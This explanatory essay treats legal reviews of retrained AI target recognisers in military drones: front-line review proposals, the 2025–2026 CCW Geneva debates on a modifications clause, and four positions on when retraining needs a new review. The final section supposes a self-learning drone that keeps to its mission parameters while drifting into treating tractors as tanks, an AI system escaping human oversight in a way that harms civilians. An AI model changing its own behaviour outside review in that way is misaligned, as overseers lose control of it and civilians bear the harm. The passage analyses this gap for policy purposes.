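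A retrained model is more likely to affect the rest of the opinion. Lawyers also assess restrictions on a weapon's use and the plan for employing it, and they can recommend training or rules of engagement. Suppose the old model never confused silage heaps with tanks, so the lawyers allowed unpiloted attacks near farms. If the new model does confuse them, the drone is still a lawful weapon, but unpiloted attacks near farms may no longer be lawful. Lawyers who reviewed only the three questions would miss this.

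### Moving the review closer to the front

McKee and Colclough support legal reviews but think that the Army's central office can't keep up with battlefield changes, and they call it a single point of failure. If an army has 20 kinds of drone and retrains each one's recogniser ten times a year, a rule requiring a legal review for every retraining would produce 200 requests a year from recognisers alone.

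The first proposal is to let unit lawyers write preliminary reviews, with final approval moving up the legal chain as a weapon matures. For example, a brigade's lawyer could draft an opinion while the unit is still experimenting. Units already have these lawyers. Article 82 of Additional Protocol I requires legal advisers to be available to commanders, and the United States has not objected to that article.

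A second option is to delegate categories of review to regional commands. Headquarters would review the basic weapon once, and the regional command would review later modifications. McKee and Colclough also want the Army to define "substantial modification" more strictly and to decide at what point retraining on new enemy tactics needs a new review, but they don't propose an answer.

The third proposal keeps the work at headquarters but gives it to a board that can put urgent cases first, with AI tools to screen and rank the requests.

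Moving the lawyer closer to the front shortens the wait for a signature, but the lawyer still needs evidence of how the updated model behaves. A brigade lawyer can read a test report in an hour. Without one, the lawyer has to rely on the developers' description of the update, and a description of a retraining ("added 4,000 pictures of tanks with tyres") is very little help in predicting what the model will do. Two regional commands could also reach different opinions about the same weights, and a lawyer who works for the commander who wants the update is under more pressure to agree than one in Washington.

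These problems seem manageable if the lawyer gets a standard set of test results with every model, including errors on civilian vehicles, and if the commands share their opinions. The AI screening tool is riskier. If it ranks requests by their written descriptions, it will probably put a new seed at the bottom of the list.

### The Geneva clause on modifications

States have been discussing much the same threshold at the United Nations in Geneva, in a group of government experts under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The treaty restricts weapons such as mines and incendiaries through separate protocols. The group's task for 2026 was to agree on elements of a possible instrument on lethal autonomous weapons.

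*CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025) contains an early version of the clause on updates. Under this version, States "should" ensure a review of any further development or modification that has a "significant impact" on how an existing weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, or on its anticipated effects. Retraining a recogniser affects how the weapon identifies targets, so a retrained model could fall outside the clause only if the impact were not "significant".

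At consultations in January, some participants objected that the text recommended reviews, testing and training instead of requiring them, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*. A few also wanted the text to say that changes to an AI system must lead to new training and technical support, because developers update such systems continuously. That would help operators whose habits fit the old model. In March, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots (2026) pointed out that Article 36 already legally requires states bound by it to conduct reviews.

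By the September session, the clause had become paragraph 39(b), and the threshold was a "substantial" impact. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) records the debate. It is a machine-made transcript that drops some paragraph letters, but it is still clear enough from the arguments who wanted what.

Pakistan, Brazil, Ireland, the United Arab Emirates and the ICRC supported the clause. Pakistan's delegate said reviewing modifications matters more for autonomous systems than for any earlier weapon. Brazil called it essential because these systems keep developing. The Emirates particularly wanted to keep the word "substantial" so that minor changes wouldn't automatically trigger a review.

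New Zealand also wanted a clause on modifications but objected to the threshold of "substantial impact", because a state may need a review to find out whether a modification meets it. Its delegate preferred to cover modifications that "may affect" the listed functions, and suggested "material impact" as an alternative. The objection is strong for trained models, because an army can learn the size of the effect only by testing the new weights, and that testing is already much of the work of a review.

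Russia wanted to delete the clause, arguing that the ordinary duty to review weapons already covers it. But states don't agree that a retrained weapon is a new one, which weakens this argument. In the same debate, the United States insisted that the duty applies to new weapons and asked for the word "new" in the text.

The American delegation proposed either deleting the clause or replacing it with a legal test. Under this test, states should review a modification if it could make every use of the weapon unlawful, or if it could substantially change the circumstances in which they may lawfully use it. The test works well for the drone that starts to confuse silage heaps with tanks, because it directs attention to where the army may still use the drone. Brazil thought the wording might avoid the long dispute over "substantial impact". But a state would need legal advice to know whether the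 circumstances of lawful use could change, so New Zealand's objection also applies to the American version.

Türkiye, which isn't bound by Article 36, wanted weaker verbs throughout the paragraph, such as "endeavor to ensure" instead of "ensure".

### The September report and the November mandate

The chair circulated a revised draft on 3 September. In another United Nations transcript, Peru's delegate values the provisions on legal reviews, including those for modified systems, and India's delegate says that paragraph 37 still needs discussion. Türkiye's statement shortly before adoption, in a third United Nations transcript, shows that the text on reviews had ended up in paragraph 37 and lists that paragraph among those that use "must". Türkiye accepted "must" on the understanding that it binds each state only to the extent of that state's existing obligations.

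The experts adopted their report by consensus, according to the United Nations. The authoritative final wording is in the official document, which UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists as CCW/GGE.1/2026/3. Statements made before adoption indicate that the revised draft still included reviews of modifications and that the paragraph kept its "must", but they don't establish whether the threshold remained "substantial".

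Even a strong clause would not have bound anyone yet, because the report only contains elements for a future instrument. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that the treaty's Seventh Review Conference in November gave a group of experts until late 2028 to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be a binding protocol. The conference did not give the group a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty.

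Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the decision a significant achievement and said a binding instrument was still possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity, since 163 states in a General Assembly committee had called for negotiations the month before. Until the experts finish, armies that retrain their weapons have only their own national rules and, where it applies, Article 36 to go by.

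### Four positions on retrained models

Nearly everyone in these debates accepts that some updates need a new review, but they disagree about which ones. Three example updates to a tank recogniser make the disagreement easier to judge. In the first, the developers retrain it on the same data with a new seed. In the second, they add pictures of disguised tanks to the training data. In the third, they add a new class of target, pickups with a machine gun in the back.

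| Position | New seed | Disguised tanks | Armed pickups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review every retraining | New review | New review | New review |
| Review only material changes | Review only if tests reveal a material difference | Disputed | New review |
| Approve limits in advance | Install if it passes | Install if the limits cover the disguise and it passes | New review |
| Review continuously | Lawyers see the results before release | Lawyers help choose the test pictures | Lawyers take part from the start |

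Few people openly defend reviewing every retraining. The literal requirement in Directive 2311.01 comes closest to demanding it, as does New Zealand's "may affect" wording, since almost any retraining may affect how a drone identifies targets. The advantage is that nobody has to guess in advance whether a change is important. McKee and Colclough raise the best objection, which is about speed. If lawyers have to examine 200 retrained models a year, they may approve most of them without reading the files, and the few dangerous models will get no more attention than the rest.

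The most common position is that only material changes need a new review. Directive 3000.09 and the Army regulation use versions of this rule, and the Emirates defended it in Geneva. It means lawyers don't have to review trivial changes, such as a corrected spelling mistake in a menu. But someone has to decide what is material, and the change request for a trained model is a poor guide. In the example of the disguised tanks, two officials could disagree in good faith, one saying the change is not material because the drone still attacks only tanks, and the other saying it is because the enemy's countermeasures are new. Small updates can also add up to a large change, as they can under a performance envelope.

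Approving limits in advance is the legal counterpart of the performance envelope. McKee and Colclough's plan for one review of the basic weapon, followed by local reviews of modifications, partly follows this approach. Directive 3000.09 also allows it, because a change within the scope of the old approval needs no new one. The approach works best for a new seed, because the lawyers have already decided which errors on tractors and buses they can accept, and the testers only have to check that the new model stays within those limits.

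The main objection to advance approval is that lawyers would be approving models that don't exist yet, and the limits cover only the dangers somebody thought to test. An army can have a lawyer check the limits again whenever the enemy uses a new disguise, but then it no longer relies on advance approval alone.

Goussac and Liivoja come closest to continuous review. They observe that buying AI is often more like buying a service than buying goods, because the supplier keeps changing it, and they want states to conduct legal reviews at suitable points as it changes. In the disguised-tank example, a lawyer who joins while the team is choosing pictures can ask about silage before anybody trains a model, which takes much less work than finding the problem in a finished model.

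The United States objected in Geneva that Article 36 names particular stages and doesn't require reviews across a weapon's whole life. That is a fair reading, though the treaty doesn't prevent a state from doing more. The practical objections are more serious. Goussac and Liivoja themselves describe finding the time and resources as a key challenge. Manufacturers also hold much of the performance data, and contracts can stop them from sharing it. A lawyer who has advised a team for months may find it hard to tell them to stop, so the process still needs a point at which somebody can refuse to release the model.

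All four positions lead to a new review for the armed pickups. Civilians drive pickups too, and a drone that mistakes a ladder for a machine gun will attack a civilian pickup. But a new class in the software doesn't always add a target to the approval. If the officials approved attacks on all armoured vehicles, a new class for infantry fighting vehicles only gives a separate name to something the drone was already allowed to attack. The new class still needs testing for its effect on the old ones.

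The positions differ less in practice than in the table, because they all require the same test results. An army could have engineers test every retrained model against the facts in the legal opinion, and call in a lawyer whenever the model fails, the enemy uses a new disguise or the list of targets grows. Retraining with a new seed would then usually require computing time but no legal work, leaving lawyers to focus on disguises and new targets, where their judgement is most useful.

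### Weapons that learn in use

All of this assumes the army has a finished model to test. If a drone used continual learning and changed its weights after each flight, a duty to review every retraining would require a legal review after each flight, which would in effect ban such drones. Requiring a review only after material changes would work little better, because nobody would know whether the last flight had caused one.

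Limits set in advance could work if the drone tested itself. After each training step, it could run 1,500 stored pictures of tractors and return to its old weights if it made more mistakes than the limit allowed. At 30 pictures a second, this would take 50 seconds. But like any test set, this one would become less reliable with repeated use. The check also wouldn't itself be a legal review, because the lawyers would have made their judgement when they accepted the pictures and the limit. For a weapon that learns, continuous review therefore largely becomes approval in advance.

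One provision discussed in Geneva in January would have stopped a system from "significantly" changing its mission parameters without human intervention. Reaching Critical Will reports that some participants were concerned about this wording. Even a strict version would leave a gap, because mission parameters are things like the area, time and kind of target. A drone could keep to all of them, with its target still set to "tank", while gradually learning to classify tractors as tanks.
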